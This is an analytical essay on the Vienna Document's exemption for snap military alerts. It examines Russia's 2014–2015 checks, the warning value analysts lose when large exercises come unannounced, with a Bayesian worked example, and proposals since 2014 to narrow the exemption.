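Other states could question Russia about the checks without first settling whether they broke the rules. Canada, Estonia, Ukraine and the United States sent Russia risk-reduction requests between March and May 2014. The United States sent its request on 28 March. *Remarks on Military Activities of the Russian Federation* (Baer, 2014) lists its questions, which covered the purpose and expected duration of the activities, the composition and strength of the forces, and the units they belonged to.

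Russia replied but did not provide all the information, according to Anthony in *The application of European confidence-building measures and confidence- and security-building measures*. The requesting states then used their right to ask for a meeting, and meetings took place on 7, 17 and 30 April. Russia stayed away from the first and last and appeared only at the very end of the second, according to an American statement published by the OSCE.

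In an explanation carried by Johnson's Russia List, the Russian Foreign Ministry said there had been no grounds for calling the first meeting or for using the consultation procedure at all. In November the Russian delegation added that the detail of its answers had matched how specific and credible the requests were. In another statement published by the OSCE, the United States insisted that its concerns were "serious and genuine" and called Russia's absence inconsistent with both the letter and the spirit of the Vienna Document.

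The Americans had the stronger argument. In Anthony's paraphrase, the document says that the meeting "is to be convened" within 48 hours, and the procedure would be useless if the state under suspicion could decide that the suspicion was groundless. Of all the complaints from 2014, this one depends least on disputed facts, since everyone at the meeting could see that Russia was absent. But it concerns the buildup that followed the February check, so it doesn't establish whether the check itself broke the rules.

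Russia could point to a precedent from 1999, when it and Belarus invoked the same chapter over the Kosovo crisis and the United States argued that complying would endanger NATO's operational security. Anthony finds that the Western response was broadly similar to Russia's in 2014. This makes the American indignation look selective, but it doesn't show that Russia was right.

A yearly quota limited how many inspections Russia had to accept. Latvia and Switzerland each used one early in the year during large military activities in north-western Russia, very probably the February check. Brookings reports that other states also used both of the year's evaluation visits, which let foreign officers examine a particular unit at its base, on the same activities. One inspection was left when troops gathered near Ukraine, and Ukraine used it to send a team to the Belgorod and Kursk regions. Russia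 could have accepted more inspections voluntarily but showed no interest in doing so.

States made up some of the shortfall with observation flights. The Open Skies Treaty let its 34 members fly over one another's territory with cameras of limited resolution, and on 20 March a Ukrainian aircraft and a joint American-German flight both photographed Russian territory. Antonov cited such visits in Russia's defence. In TASS's *Foreign observers carry out 8 inspections in Russia's territory* (2014), he said that foreigners had made eight inspections in a month, seven of them near the Ukrainian border, and dismissed reports of a buildup as information warfare. His count must have included overflights, since the Vienna Document quota did not allow that many inspections.

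Sources disagree about what the inspections and flights achieved. Brookings thought they had given useful indications of the buildup and some extra transparency. Anthony, reviewing the whole year, found that they had not clarified events on the ground and that their results remained contested. The two judgements differ less than they seem to, because an inspector can establish that there are tanks in a wood near Belgorod but not what orders their crews have been given, which was what observers most wanted to know by April.

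Other states learned least about Crimea. At Ukraine's invitation, 30 states sent unarmed personnel in March, but armed men repeatedly turned them back from the peninsula. Russia came to see the whole system as biased. It received six inspections and evaluation visits in 2014, while the average country received about three, and it complained that governments were using them to show support for Kyiv.

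### The check of March 2015

The next dispute started at 08:00 Moscow time on 16 March 2015, when Russia put its Northern Fleet and some airborne units on alert. Norway was then holding Joint Viking, an exercise with 5,000 troops in Finnmark, the county that borders Russia. Norway had been planning the exercise since 2013. It was too small to require notice, but Norway announced it in advance and invited Russian inspectors, who did not respond.

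Russia announced 38,000 personnel, the same number as the year before, with 41 warships, 15 submarines and 110 aircraft and helicopters. Units of the Southern district and the Baltic Fleet joined on the second day. NATO StratCom COE's *Russian snap exercises in the High North*, a case study by a NATO-accredited research centre, gives an eventual total of 80,000 personnel, 65 warships and 220 aircraft. That total comes from the European Leadership Network, the think tank that published *Preparing for the Worst*. A chart from late April, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *NATO-Russia Exercise Gap* (2015), still listed "38,000+".

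According to TASS, Antonov said on 17 March 2015 that Russia had informed the OSCE states as a "gesture of good will", because the troops and equipment did not exceed the levels in the Vienna Document. TASS gave the total as 38,000 and said the drills would last until 21 March. In 2014 Antonov had used 38,000 for the troops that counted toward those levels, but the 2015 figure covered everyone, including sailors, and the number that counted was apparently below 9,000.

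The northern part of the exercise, taken alone, could have stayed below the 9,000-troop threshold for notification, because much of the force was at sea or in the air. *Russian Snap Military Exercise in March of 2015* (Stiberg, 2017) identifies the land forces as, most likely, one brigade of naval infantry, two motorised rifle brigades and parts of the 98th Airborne Division. At full strength these units would easily exceed 9,000 troops, but they would not if each sent only two or three battalions.

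The Norwegian broadcaster TV2 reported in a 20 March headline, cited by NATO StratCom COE, that the force was nine times larger than Russia was telling Norway. If TV2 was comparing with the total of 80,000, Russia had declared just under 9,000. That figure is a guess based on a headline, but it fits Antonov's claim and would mean that Russia had given Norway some information about the force.

Stiberg found no Russian statement about the exercise in the journals of the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation for 18 and 25 March, and concluded that there was no hard evidence that Russia had given prior notification. The journals are weak evidence either way, though, because states normally send notifications over a dedicated communications network and do not need to announce them at a meeting.

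### One activity or several

Russia's obligations to its neighbours in March 2015 depend on whether its drills counted as one activity or several. If the northern drills were separate from those in the Baltic, the south and the Far East, and their land forces stayed below 9,000, the rules required nothing and Russia's announcement was a courtesy. If all the drills west of the Urals were one activity, its land forces very likely exceeded the notification threshold and probably the observation threshold too. If they exceeded both, Russia had to give notice on 16 March and invite observers from 08:00 on 19 March, with more than two days of the exercise left.

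Several facts suggest that the drills were a single activity. Putin ordered the check, and Golts observed at the time that the ministry presented everything, from submarine hunts in the north to a mock battle in the Black Sea, as part of it. The drills ran at the same time and ended together. According to Stiberg, the National Defence Control Centre in Moscow controlled and coordinated all of them in real time.

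The opposite case depends on the word "operational". Armies usually distinguish the strategic level, where the general staff directs a whole war, from the operational level, where a commander runs a campaign in one region. Russia's districts and its new northern command each had an operational headquarters. Stiberg describes the Black Sea and Baltic fleets as conducting "separate but coordinated exercises". On this view, Moscow directed strategy and each region had its own operational command, so there were at least four activities.

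Under this strict reading, a state could claim more commands the more districts it involved, so a nationwide exercise for 80,000 troops would be easier to hold without observers than a regional one for 15,000. The drafters can't have wanted that, but they wrote "operational", and a state that invokes the word is relying on the text as written. Whether this is a breach or misuse depends on which reading is right, and nobody has the authority to decide.

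Norway made no complaint to the OSCE. On 17 March its defence minister, Ine Eriksen Søreide, confirmed that Norway had received no advance notice and said it would watch whether the exercise stayed within the rules. Newsinenglish.no's *Norway following drama in Arctic* (2015) also reports that military experts considered the lack of notice a violation if the exercise involved both aircraft and army troops. The head of Norwegian military intelligence took the opposite view the same day. On 20 March, a day before the exercise ended, Søreide said that as things looked, it had not required advance notification, "but it was large".

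Her answer was correct but incomplete. No alert activity requires advance notification, but she did not say whether Russia owed a notice on the day or should have invited observers on the 19th. Norway also had reasons to be relaxed, since it was used to Russian exercises in the north and wanted to maintain working relations with the Northern Fleet. Lithuania, which borders Kaliningrad, kept its armed forces at maximum readiness throughout.

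NATO also avoided alleging a breach, but for a different reason. Its spokesperson accused Russia of misuse, saying that snap exercises ran "counter to the spirit of the Vienna Document". NATO was looking at about a dozen checks over two years, while Norway was judging one nearby exercise, and NATO StratCom COE suggests that this explains most of the difference between them. NATO later said that Russia had deliberately circumvented the requirements and routinely used the exception.

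### Observers or readiness

The accusation of misuse is stronger if Russia chose surprise to escape scrutiny. Golts thinks it did, arguing that some exercises prepare for real operations, that advance announcements and foreign observers would get in the way, and that the ministry therefore turned increasingly to snap checks. The United States made nearly the same claim in a statement published by the OSCE, saying that the checks "appear structured to evade existing reporting requirements". The planned Zapad exercises give this view some support, since the outside estimates that NATO (2017) lists are far above the totals Russia announced.

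The counterargument is that Russia needed to test its newly reformed army. Stiberg concluded that the March 2015 check was meant to test the reformed forces and show NATO the results, which would have been hard to do in secret. The other checks also look more like tests of readiness than attempts to avoid observers. Russia held some of the largest in the Far East, where it did not have to invite observers, and several of the first ones in 2013 were apparently too small to require any. Nearly all lasted more than three days, whereas a planner mainly concerned with the 72-hour rule would have kept them shorter.

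Readiness therefore seems the better explanation of why Russia held the checks, but it does not explain how Russia counted them. By the fourth day of an alert the surprise is over, and foreign observers can no longer spoil a test of how fast a brigade leaves its barracks. A ministry interested only in readiness could have invited observers on 1 March 2014, risking little except embarrassment if another helicopter failed to start.

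## What a warning analyst loses when large activities come unannounced

When a snap check takes an army out of its barracks, neighbouring states have to work out why, whether or not the check is lawful. This is the job of warning analysts, intelligence officers who look for signs that another state is preparing to attack. Prior notification helps them even if nobody reads the details, because when states announce their genuine exercises, an unannounced mobilisation stands out. Frequent snap checks weaken that signal, just as frequent surprise fire drills make office workers slower to leave when the alarm rings.

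Routine use of the exemption removes most of this contrast, though using it once in ten years does little harm. Lee Litzenberger, deputy US envoy to NATO until 2017, argues in *Beyond Zapad 2017* (2017) that the drafters never meant states to use the exemption routinely.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating an estimate from new evidence, shows how large the loss can be. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on strategic warning for the US government from 1949 to 1980, wanted analysts to ask how well each piece of information fitted an attack, peace, or something in between (*Anticipating Surprise*, 2002). She mentions Bayes' rule as the best-known formal version of this practice, which she thought analysts should follow even without the formula.

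The figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose a state has a 0.1% chance of attacking in any given month, or about one attack every 83 years. Suppose also that an unannounced mobilisation precedes 90% of attacks, and that all other unannounced mobilisations are training. The table compares 100,000 months in which surprise training is rare with 100,000 months in which it is routine.

| | Surprise training in 0.5% of months | Surprise training in 25% of months |
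|---|---|---|
| Months with an attack | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks that follow an unannounced mobilisation | 90 | 90 |
| Months without an attack | 99,900 | 99,900 |
| Unannounced mobilisations for training | about 500 | 24,975 |
| All unannounced mobilisations | about 590 | 25,065 |
| Share that lead to an attack | 90 ÷ 590 = about 15% | 90 ÷ 25,065 = about 0.36% |

The likelihood ratio gives the same result more quickly. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if an attack is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if no attack is coming. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.005, or 180, when surprise training is rare, and 0.9 ÷ 0.25, or 3.6, when it is routine. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an attack by this ratio. The odds start at 1 to 999, so they rise to 180 to 999 (a probability of about 15%) when surprise training is rare, but only to 3.6 to 999 (about 0.36%) when it is routine.

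At 15%, the alarm is still false about six times out of seven, but the risk is high enough to wake a minister and demand an explanation. At 0.36%, few governments would do much, even though the tanks look the same. The 25% figure is plausible, since the 24 large checks that Russia reported by November 2017 come to about one every ten weeks, although some were in the Far East.

Routine surprise training mostly damages the analyst's ability to recognise danger. A month in which the analyst sees no unannounced mobilisation remains almost as reassuring as before, since the chance of an attack falls to about 0.010% in the first world and 0.013% in the second.

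The example leaves out politics, which can matter more than anything an army does. If a crisis had already led an analyst to put the chance of an attack that month at 5%, an unannounced mobilisation would raise that estimate to about 90% where surprise training is rare, but only to about 16% where it is routine. The analyst would still have reason to worry about a snap check during a crisis, though much less than when such exercises were rare.

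### Time, contrast and attention

Analysts lose preparation time because the exemption cuts the notice period from 42 days to none. This loss applies to genuine exercises, since few attackers would announce an attack anyway. With six weeks' notice, analysts could look up the units, compare the plan with earlier years and arrange satellite coverage. With a snap check, they have to do this while the troops are already moving. Grabo describes how, in a crisis, analysts spend most of their time scanning incoming reports, and important facts get lost because nobody has time to think about what they mean.

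The loss of contrast is the fall in the likelihood ratio from 180 to 3.6. It would affect even a perfect analyst with unlimited time, because the evidence itself is weaker.

The loss of attention affects only real analysts, who get tired. Grabo warned that floods of planted reports exhaust analysts and can cause a run of false alarms, after which people are less likely to believe a true one. Snap checks could plausibly have the same effect. An analyst who has correctly concluded that the latest check carries a 0.36% risk should still look for signs of something worse, but may not bother after twenty harmless checks.

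Good evidence of this loss is hard to find, because a tired analyst and a well-calibrated one often behave alike. NATO StratCom COE found that Norway treated the large snap check of March 2015 as part of an "accepted normality" rather than an exceptional threat. The Norwegians may have grown used to Russian exercises and stopped looking closely, or they may have looked closely and correctly judged this one harmless.

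Analysts lose time whenever a state uses the exemption, and this is the only one of the three losses that the exemption causes by itself. They lose contrast only if a state uses the exemption often. How much attention they lose depends on how many alarms they have to deal with, whatever the cause. Frequent announced exercises would tire them too, though probably less, because they could check each exercise against its notice.

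States can also weaken the contrast between announced and unannounced activity without using the exemption, by splitting exercises into parts too small to require notice. Russia no longer implements the Vienna Document, so its neighbours can't count on notice of its planned exercises either. For now, the exemption therefore makes little difference to what they learn.

### How exercises covered the invasion of Czechoslovakia

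Armies used exercises as cover long before the exemption existed. The best-known Cold War case is the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, which ended the reforms of the Communist leader Alexander Dubček. Blackwill and Legro base their account of the exercises that covered it on studies by John Caravelli and Christopher Jones. The CIA's *Strategic Warning and The Role of Intelligence*, a later collection of essays and declassified documents, identifies three such exercises:

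| Exercise | Dates in 1968 | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Šumava | 20–30 June | Headquarters and communications training inside Czechoslovakia |
| Niemen | 23 July–10 August | Supply and other rear services |
| Skyshield | 11–20 August | Air defence |

The first troops for the Šumava exercise entered Czechoslovakia on 31 May, and some stayed until 3 August, more than a month after it had officially ended. For the Niemen exercise, the Soviet Union called up reservists, took lorries from the civilian economy and mobilised forces from Latvia to Ukraine. Blackwill and Legro, drawing on Jeffrey Simon's work, add that the Soviet Union sent troops across Poland with the supplies to sustain them. The Skyshield exercise ended on 20 August, and the invasion began that night with about 250,000 men. According to Grabo, all the supposed exercises in July and August were actually the mobilisation and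 deployment of the invasion force.

No rule on notification existed in 1968, but Moscow publicly announced the Niemen exercise on 23 July, the day it began. Other governments received an innocent explanation for the troop movements and had no time to examine it beforehand. A state using the alert exemption today would also give notice when the activity began.

The exercises gave the Soviet army only partial cover. CIA analysts found Niemen the most ominous of the three, and in early August the agency reported that the army had completed enough preparations to intervene. But most American analysts still expected restraint. The Soviet leaders made their final decision only on 18 August, so even a perfect reading of July's troop movements could not have revealed it. The exercises did little to hide how ready the army was and mainly gave people who hoped there would be no invasion a reason to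 keep hoping.

### Other signs of an attack

An analyst can judge a mobilisation by more than its size. An army that expects to fight sets up field hospitals for casualties, issues live ammunition, cancels leave and stays in the field longer than training requires. If these signs reliably distinguish an attack from a drill, losing prior notification matters much less.

Grabo's work supports this objection well. She thought medical support might differ more between peace and war than any other part of supply, because combat units need far more drugs, doctors and hospital beds. In 1968, the divisions around Czechoslovakia could conceivably have been there only to apply pressure. But for analysts who expected an invasion, the build-up of supplies was perhaps the most decisive evidence, because only an invasion would have required so much.

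However, the clearest signs can appear weeks before an attack and leave its timing open. The CIA's *Strategic Warning* explains that large deployments and supply movements are the easiest preparations to see, while the last steps, such as issuing ammunition, are harder to spot or interpret. In 1945, Japanese intelligence watched Soviet forces build up near Manchuria for about six months. According to Grabo, it correctly concluded that they could attack at any time after 1 August, but received no further warning before the attack on 8 August.

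An attacker can also fake some of the signs. Grabo's list of tricks includes announcing leave just before an attack, and even handing out real passes for a day or so. The length of an exercise is harder to fake. Blackwill and Legro found that most exercises on both sides lasted four to twelve days, and that the rare longer Warsaw Pact exercises coincided with crises, including those in Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Poland in 1980 and 1981. But a neighbour who relies on this pattern has to wait until the thirteenth day, and Blackwill and Legro point out that a short-warning attack could come within fifteen days.

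A small attack may also come without the signs of a big war, such as the medical units that American analysts looked for near Ukraine in February 2014.

If mobilisation carries little information, the analyst is less certain even after seeing another, reliable sign of attack. Suppose field hospitals are 20 times as likely to appear before an attack as during a drill, whether or not surprise drills are common. In the worked example, seeing them would raise the estimated chance of an attack from 15% to about 78% where surprise training is rare, but only from 0.36% to about 7% where it is routine. For the analyst to be equally certain in both cases, the signs other than mobilisation would have to be 50 times as strong where surprise training is routine.

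Grabo's test for real preparations is whether they include activities an army rarely or never carries out in peacetime. The more of its war plan an army rehearses in snap checks, the fewer such activities remain.

### Better satellites

Satellites have improved greatly since negotiators agreed the exemption in 1986. In 1968, an American reconnaissance satellite photographed Soviet aircraft crowded onto airfields and vehicles painted with white crosses to distinguish them from identical Czechoslovak ones. But the pictures were on film, and the Americans did not recover the canister until after the invasion of Czechoslovakia. An article in War on the Rocks points out that before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, anyone could follow the build-up in commercial satellite images and social media posts.

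Good satellite imagery helps with the loss of time, since a neighbour may notice preparations before a snap check officially starts. It does much less to help analysts distinguish mobilisations that precede attacks from those for training. Suppose better satellites raise the share of mobilisations that analysts detect from 60% to 100%. Detections of both kinds rise by the same proportion, so the likelihood ratio is still 3.6.

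Satellites could raise the ratio if they also showed details that differ between training and war, such as field hospitals. But War on the Rocks makes the general point that detecting troops and equipment is fairly easy, and judging what a government intends to do with them is much harder. Copple, interviewed in the U.S. Army War College's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, gives a mass mobilisation with an unknown destination as an example of ambiguous warning. Russia had also described its April 2021 build-up as a surprise check, so an analyst who saw a similar force assemble the following winter had a recent example of a build-up that did not lead to an invasion.

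Warning does not always stop an attack. FPRI's *The Art of the Possible* (2022) concludes that the Vienna Document made it possible to call out the Russian build-up before the 2022 invasion, but not to reverse it or prevent the attack.

### False notices

A state planning an attack could send the required notice 42 days ahead and call its preparations an exercise. If every attacker did this, an unannounced mobilisation would no longer be evidence of an attack, and the contrast in the worked example would disappear.

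Russia's Kavkaz 2008 exercise, held near Georgia just before the two countries went to war, shows that the danger is real. Russia announced 8,000 troops, but NATO puts the actual number at 40,000. General Yuri Netkachev told a Russian newspaper that officials had understated the figures to avoid inviting foreign observers. The exercise ended on 2 August, but troops stayed on the Georgian border, and about 40,000 began operations in Georgia on 7 August.

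Even a false announcement gives neighbours something to check. In 2008, they could have noticed that there were more troops than announced and that the troops had not gone home on time, which left five days to ask why. Those five days did not save Georgia, but they are more than a neighbour gets when a snap check turns into an attack before its announced end.

Such discrepancies don't always mean that an attack is coming. Russia and Belarus announced that Zapad 2017 would run from 14 to 20 September, but according to Litzenberger, signs along Belarus's western border warned residents to keep away from early August until the end of September. No attack followed. If a state regularly gives false dates and numbers, its neighbours can infer little from another false report about whether it is preparing to attack.

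An attacker who uses a false notice also has to commit to a date and a plausible force six weeks ahead. This is difficult in a fast-moving crisis, so some attackers will not manage it or not bother. If half of all attackers sent false notices, an unannounced mobilisation in the worked example would still mean about an 8% chance of attack where surprise training is rare. That is lower than the original 15%, but more than twenty times the 0.36% chance where surprise training is routine and no attacker sends a false notice.

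## Proposals to narrow the exemption and the objections to them

Western governments have tried several times since 2014 to tighten the rules on snap exercises. The most serious attempt was a package of changes that 32 states proposed in October 2019. It would apparently have kept the alert exemption but made large alerts more open to other states. Russia refused to negotiate unless NATO first changed its whole policy towards Russia, so the exemption still has its 2011 wording.

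### What made the exemption easy to use

A state can use the exemption without anyone's agreement. It decides for itself whether its troops had advance notice and does not have to offer evidence.

The exemption also sets no clear limit on the size or frequency of alerts. States have never settled whether the constraining provisions cover alerts. If they do not, a state may call out 10,000 troops or 100,000, as often as its resources allow.

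The host does not have to invite observers for the first 72 hours. Other states can demand an inspection during that time, but only if the host has not already received its annual quota of three.

Once the alert is over, the host does not have to report anything about it, including how many troops eventually took part, why it chose that week, or whether everyone went home on the announced date. Another state can ask for an explanation while the activity still looks unusual, but Russia's conduct in April 2014 showed that it may get little in response.

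### How the remedies would work

The table applies eight possible remedies to the 70-hour alert of 20,000 troops described earlier, which began at 06:00 on a Monday. The 24-hour window, the quota of two, the cap of 13,000 and the 48 hours' notice are illustrative.

| Remedy | What would change in this alert | Cost to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Observers from the first hour | Invitations go out on Monday morning, and officers already in the country could arrive that day | Staff have to look after guests while running the test |
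| A 24-hour window instead of 72 | Observers can attend for up to 46 hours | The same, but a day later |
| Two exempt alerts a year | Nothing, unless this is the third, which would need 42 days' notice | Fewer large surprise tests |
| A cap of 13,000 troops | The host has to shrink the alert or give 42 days' notice | No surprise tests of several divisions together |
| Confidential notice 48 hours ahead | A few foreign officials know by Saturday morning | The secret may leak |
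| A briefing afterwards | Other states hear who took part and why | The host may have to admit failures |
| Lower thresholds | Nothing, because 20,000 is already above them | More notices and visits for smaller alerts |
| More inspections | A neighbour can send inspectors even if others have used the first three | More visits to host and escort |

Admitting observers from the first hour would do the most to make short alerts more transparent. According to Litzenberger, the former deputy US envoy to NATO, Russia has defended the existing limits by pointing out that short-notice observation is hard to arrange. That is true for officers who have to fly in from 56 countries, but many governments already keep military attachés in the host's capital who could leave for the training area within hours. They would arrive after the alert had begun, so they would not spoil the surprise. The chance that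 observers would see tanks break down is probably a bigger obstacle than logistics. Litzenberger suspects that Russia limits access partly to control how it presents its forces, and recalls that its new T-14 tank stalled on Red Square during a parade rehearsal in 2015.

A yearly quota would restore some of the warning value that unannounced mobilisations lose when surprise exercises become routine. In the earlier worked example, with surprise training in a quarter of all months, an unannounced mobilisation had only a 0.36% chance of leading to an attack. If a quota cut surprise training to one month a year, the likelihood ratio would rise from 3.6 to 10.8, and the chance of attack to about 1.1%. The gain would be larger once a state had used up its quota, because any further unannounced mobilisation would be either a breach of the rules or preparation for an attack. A state planning an attack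 could save its quota for that purpose, but it would have to give up surprise training until then.

States could evade a size cap in the same way as the existing thresholds. Russia has repeatedly announced troop figures just below a limit, and a state that wanted to exceed a cap of 13,000 could declare 12,700 or divide the troops among several commanders. But it would still have to make a specific false statement, which satellites and inspectors might expose.

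Confidential notice would meet the original objection to telling other governments, which was that the news would get back to the soldiers. The host could tell two or three named officials, such as the chair of the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation and one senior officer from a neutral state. More cautiously, the host could give them a sealed plan to open only when the alert began. In February 2014, officials could have used such a plan to test Russia's claim that the General Staff had prepared the snap check long before the crisis in Kyiv. Neither version would warn neighbouring states, and a state that trusted none of the officials would refuse both.

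Requiring a briefing after each snap exercise would be the least burdensome change, but also the least useful while the exercise was under way. It would slowly become more useful as neighbouring states compared the host's account with what they had seen and learned how far to trust its next notice.

Lower thresholds would make more alerts subject to notification, including some that Russia has described as too small to require it. The exemption would remain, since states would still have to give notice of an alert only when the troops moved.

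Of the eight proposals, more inspections would probably help most against a state that misuses the exemption. A neighbour can request an inspection whatever the host says about the number of troops or whether the troops had warning, but the inspectors may arrive too late to see much of a three-day alert.

### What governments proposed

Several of these ideas predate the Russian snap checks. According to an OSCE article from the time, states already had about 18 further proposals before them when they adopted the 2011 edition. Some would have lowered the thresholds or raised the number of inspections. The article argues that the thresholds still reflected the Europe of 1992, when armies were much larger. Another proposal would have required notification of activities by multinational rapid reaction forces, which are meant to move at short notice.

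In 2010, on Russia's initiative, states adopted a procedure called Vienna Document Plus, which let them amend the Vienna Document one decision at a time. They took four such decisions in 2012 and 2013. *The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov 2019), a paper for the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, credits Russia with two of them, including the one asking states without a large exercise to announce a smaller one. The war in Ukraine then ended this gradual updating.

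As the first five-year deadline for a new edition approached in 2016, governments put forward many more proposals. Shakirov lists the main ones:

- France, with the support of every EU member state, proposed lower thresholds for prior notification.
- Poland, Ukraine and others wanted stronger procedures for reducing risk in a crisis.
- The United States and Russia each suggested additional inspections.
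- Germany suggested independent fact-finding missions.

None of these proposals was up for decision when the Forum for Security Co-operation met on 9 November 2016 to reissue the document. The United States Mission to the OSCE's *Reissuing the Vienna Document 2011* (2016) explains that the new edition would have contained only the four decisions already in force. It would have given inspectors a consolidated text but left the exemption unchanged. The attempt to reissue the document failed in a meeting that lasted 35 minutes.

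Western states then looked for other ways to restart the talks. Austria made modernisation a priority when it chaired the OSCE in 2017. In December 2018, at the annual meeting of foreign ministers in Milan, several states backed a draft decision on military transparency that referred to the need to modernise the Vienna Document, but the ministers did not adopt it. Shakirov (2019), in *Vienna Document Update Awaiting Better Days*, suspects that the draft's sponsors had not agreed it with Russia in advance and meant mainly to make a point.

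The 2019 package combined many of the earlier proposals. Germany worked on it with Finland and Sweden, which were then outside NATO, and presented it on 23 October. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Germany presents proposals to the OSCE on adjusting the Vienna Document* (2019) lists the inclusion of "alarm exercises" in the Vienna Document as one of the package's aims. Since the Vienna Document already covered them, the Office presumably meant stricter rules.

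The American delegation gave a fuller summary, printed in the OSCE's *928th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2019). The package would lower the thresholds for notification and observation, allow somewhat more inspections with somewhat larger teams (originally a Russian idea), and make it easier to gather impartial information when a state's activities caused concern. It would also provide "greater transparency" about large activities held without notice to the troops.

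The summary includes no explanation of how the measure on alerts would have worked and no mention of a quota or size cap. The emphasis on transparency suggests that the sponsors wanted to see more of each alert rather than limit how many a state could hold. Greater transparency would have shortened the period in which other states could not observe an alert, but a state could still have held surprise exercises often enough to make them seem normal.

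In December 2020, 45 states aimed to make "substantial progress" on an update within a year, according to the UK government's *OSCE Ministerial Council* (2020). But a second attempt to reissue the document failed in October 2021. By then the package had 34 sponsors, and France complained that Russia had refused any dialogue on it.

At that meeting, the United States applied the package to Russia's massing of troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 (OSCE, *Special Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation*, 2021). Russia called this a surprise check and gave no substantive answer to Ukraine's risk-reduction request. The package would have allowed an inspection above the yearly quota, which the United States thought would have eased tensions. Inspectors could have counted the troops and asked when they were due to leave. But the build-up that led to the invasion began only months later,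 and if Russia had not yet decided to invade, inspectors could not have found evidence of such a decision.

### Russia's reasons for refusing

Russia gave much the same explanation in 2016, 2019 and 2021. It said it could consider modernising the document only if NATO abandoned its policy of containing Russia, recognised and respected Russian interests, and restored normal relations, including between the armed forces. In 2019 it also called for less NATO activity near its borders and for troops already deployed there to return home.

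Russian officials supported these demands by arguing that the Vienna Document had always developed together with limits on weapons and that it made no sense to update one without the other. In June 2018 Anton Mazur, who led the Russian delegation, said that modernisation was impossible while NATO countries refused to discuss conventional arms control. Russia also said in the OSCE's *Séance spéciale du Forum pour la coopération en matière de sécurité* (2016) that a new edition would falsely signal that all was well.

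Shakirov supports part of this argument by noting that European states made the fastest progress on such measures when relations were improving, from the late 1980s through the 1990s. But states need openness most when relations are bad, so a government that insists on good relations first is waiting for the conditions in which the measures matter least. The talks that produced the Stockholm rules opened in January 1984, at a very tense moment in the Cold War, and succeeded once the Soviet Union accepted inspectors, well before the two alliances were on friendly terms.

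Russia also complained about timing. It said it had made 25 proposals between 2003 and 2014, and that Western governments had shown no interest in updating the document for much of that period. In 2009 Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan had submitted a draft decision on modernisation, which by Russia's account had broad support until the United States and a few others opposed it. Western governments became keen to update the document only after Russia suspended its participation in the treaty limiting heavy weapons, and their interest grew after Russia annexed Crimea. This helps explain why Russian diplomats doubted Western motives, but it does not rebut the case for better rules on alerts.

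The proposals would also have restricted Russia more than most other states, because it held most of the large snap checks that prompted them. Shakirov has pointed out that Western proposals aimed to end Russian practices that, in his view, complied with the letter of the document. The February 2014 check ran well past 72 hours, so his view is too generous in that case. It is still a fair description of Russia's general position, and a state that believes it is following the rules will want something in return for accepting stricter ones.

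Shakirov suggests that Russia might ask other states to report on forces that rotate through a country without being permanently based there, as NATO's do in the Baltic states and Poland. It might also ask them to exchange information about their navies and open naval bases to visits, and ask the United States to let Russian officers inspect its missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. American representatives had earlier suggested admitting Russian personnel to such sites, so this last request would not be unreasonable.

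He thinks, however, that Russia should oppose what he calls more intrusive measures, namely any investigation that the host cannot block and any substantial restriction on military activities. These would probably include Germany's fact-finding missions and a strict quota or size cap on alerts, but might not include observers, briefings or fuller notices.

He also suggests that Russia could have got around the deadlock by defining "modernisation" as a new edition with major changes, which would exclude single decisions under the Vienna Document Plus procedure. It could then have accepted a 48-hour window, for example, without giving up its conditions for a larger deal. At the 2021 meeting, however, the Russian delegation repeated its old conditions and said the Forum should concentrate on carrying out the existing rules.

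### NATO's own need for surprise

Western governments had their own reasons not to abolish the exemption. At the September 2014 summit, NATO leaders agreed to create a very high readiness force and, as Anthony records, to test it through short-notice exercises. A rule requiring 42 days' notice of every large alert would have made it hard to test the force as a whole, at a time when the alliance was trying to show it could reinforce its eastern members quickly.

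These plans also gave Russia an argument. Its Defence Ministry complained about NATO's growing response force, which was to have 40,000 personnel ready in 30 days instead of 45, and about stockpiles that would let troops move east faster. By the ministry's count, NATO almost doubled its exercises between 2014 and 2017, to 548 a year, about 30 of them near Russia's western borders. If the two sides had negotiated, Russia could reasonably have asked why its surprise exercises were destabilising and NATO's were not.

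NATO would have given up less than Russia by accepting a low cap on exempt alerts. Its surprise tests were much smaller than a check of several Russian armies, and an alliance has more trouble surprising its own troops when several governments have to approve an exercise and others have to let the convoys through. This is one reason a Russian negotiator would have resisted the cap. Early observation would have been more balanced, since both sides could still have called out their troops without warning.

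### Voluntary notices and briefings

Russia offered information voluntarily as an alternative to new rules. According to TASS, it had presented its notice of the March 2015 check as voluntary. In October 2019 its delegation told the Forum that it had voluntarily sent notices of snap checks many times, along with notices of exercises below the thresholds, and that it would continue to hold briefings and invite attachés.

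Russia called these notices voluntary, maintaining that the checks they covered did not fall under the Vienna Document. The sender of a voluntary notice can also leave out whatever it likes, and other states have no rule to cite if the notice is incomplete.

The United States rejected voluntary measures as a substitute for reform because they were "almost certainly not going to be implemented by all, or equally". It later cited the planned exercise Zapad 2021 as an example. Russia told the Forum that no more than 6,400 troops would take part under a single operational command, while senior Russian officials spoke publicly of about 200,000 overall. When other delegations asked how it had reached the lower figure, Russia told them to read the Vienna Document.

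Briefings for attachés had similar limits. Litzenberger describes them as one-day events for invited guests, whereas observers under the Vienna Document can follow an exercise for as long as it stays above the threshold, speak to individual soldiers and fly over the area. In 2016 Russia held the briefing for its Kavkaz exercise in occupied Crimea, and NATO attachés boycotted it. A pro-Kremlin news outlet then published a photograph from a pre-2014 event that the attachés had attended, implying that they had come to the Crimea briefing.

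The NATO-Russia Council, where the two sides could have briefed each other directly, was not a full replacement either. Western governments had suspended cooperation there after Russia annexed Crimea, and Shakirov notes that some supporters of a stronger Vienna Document hoped the document could take over part of the Council's work.

In a more recent example, Belarus began a snap check of mechanised units on 3 February 2025, which included calling up reservists and testing drones alongside ground troops. BelTA's *Belarus notifies states parties to Vienna Document of Armed Forces combat readiness* (2025), published the next day, reports that the Defence Ministry had voluntarily told the other states the check's purpose, timing and number of participants. The check was presumably below the notification threshold. A state can evidently inform its neighbours of a check at almost the same time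 as it surprises its own soldiers, although the neighbours still have to take its figures on trust.

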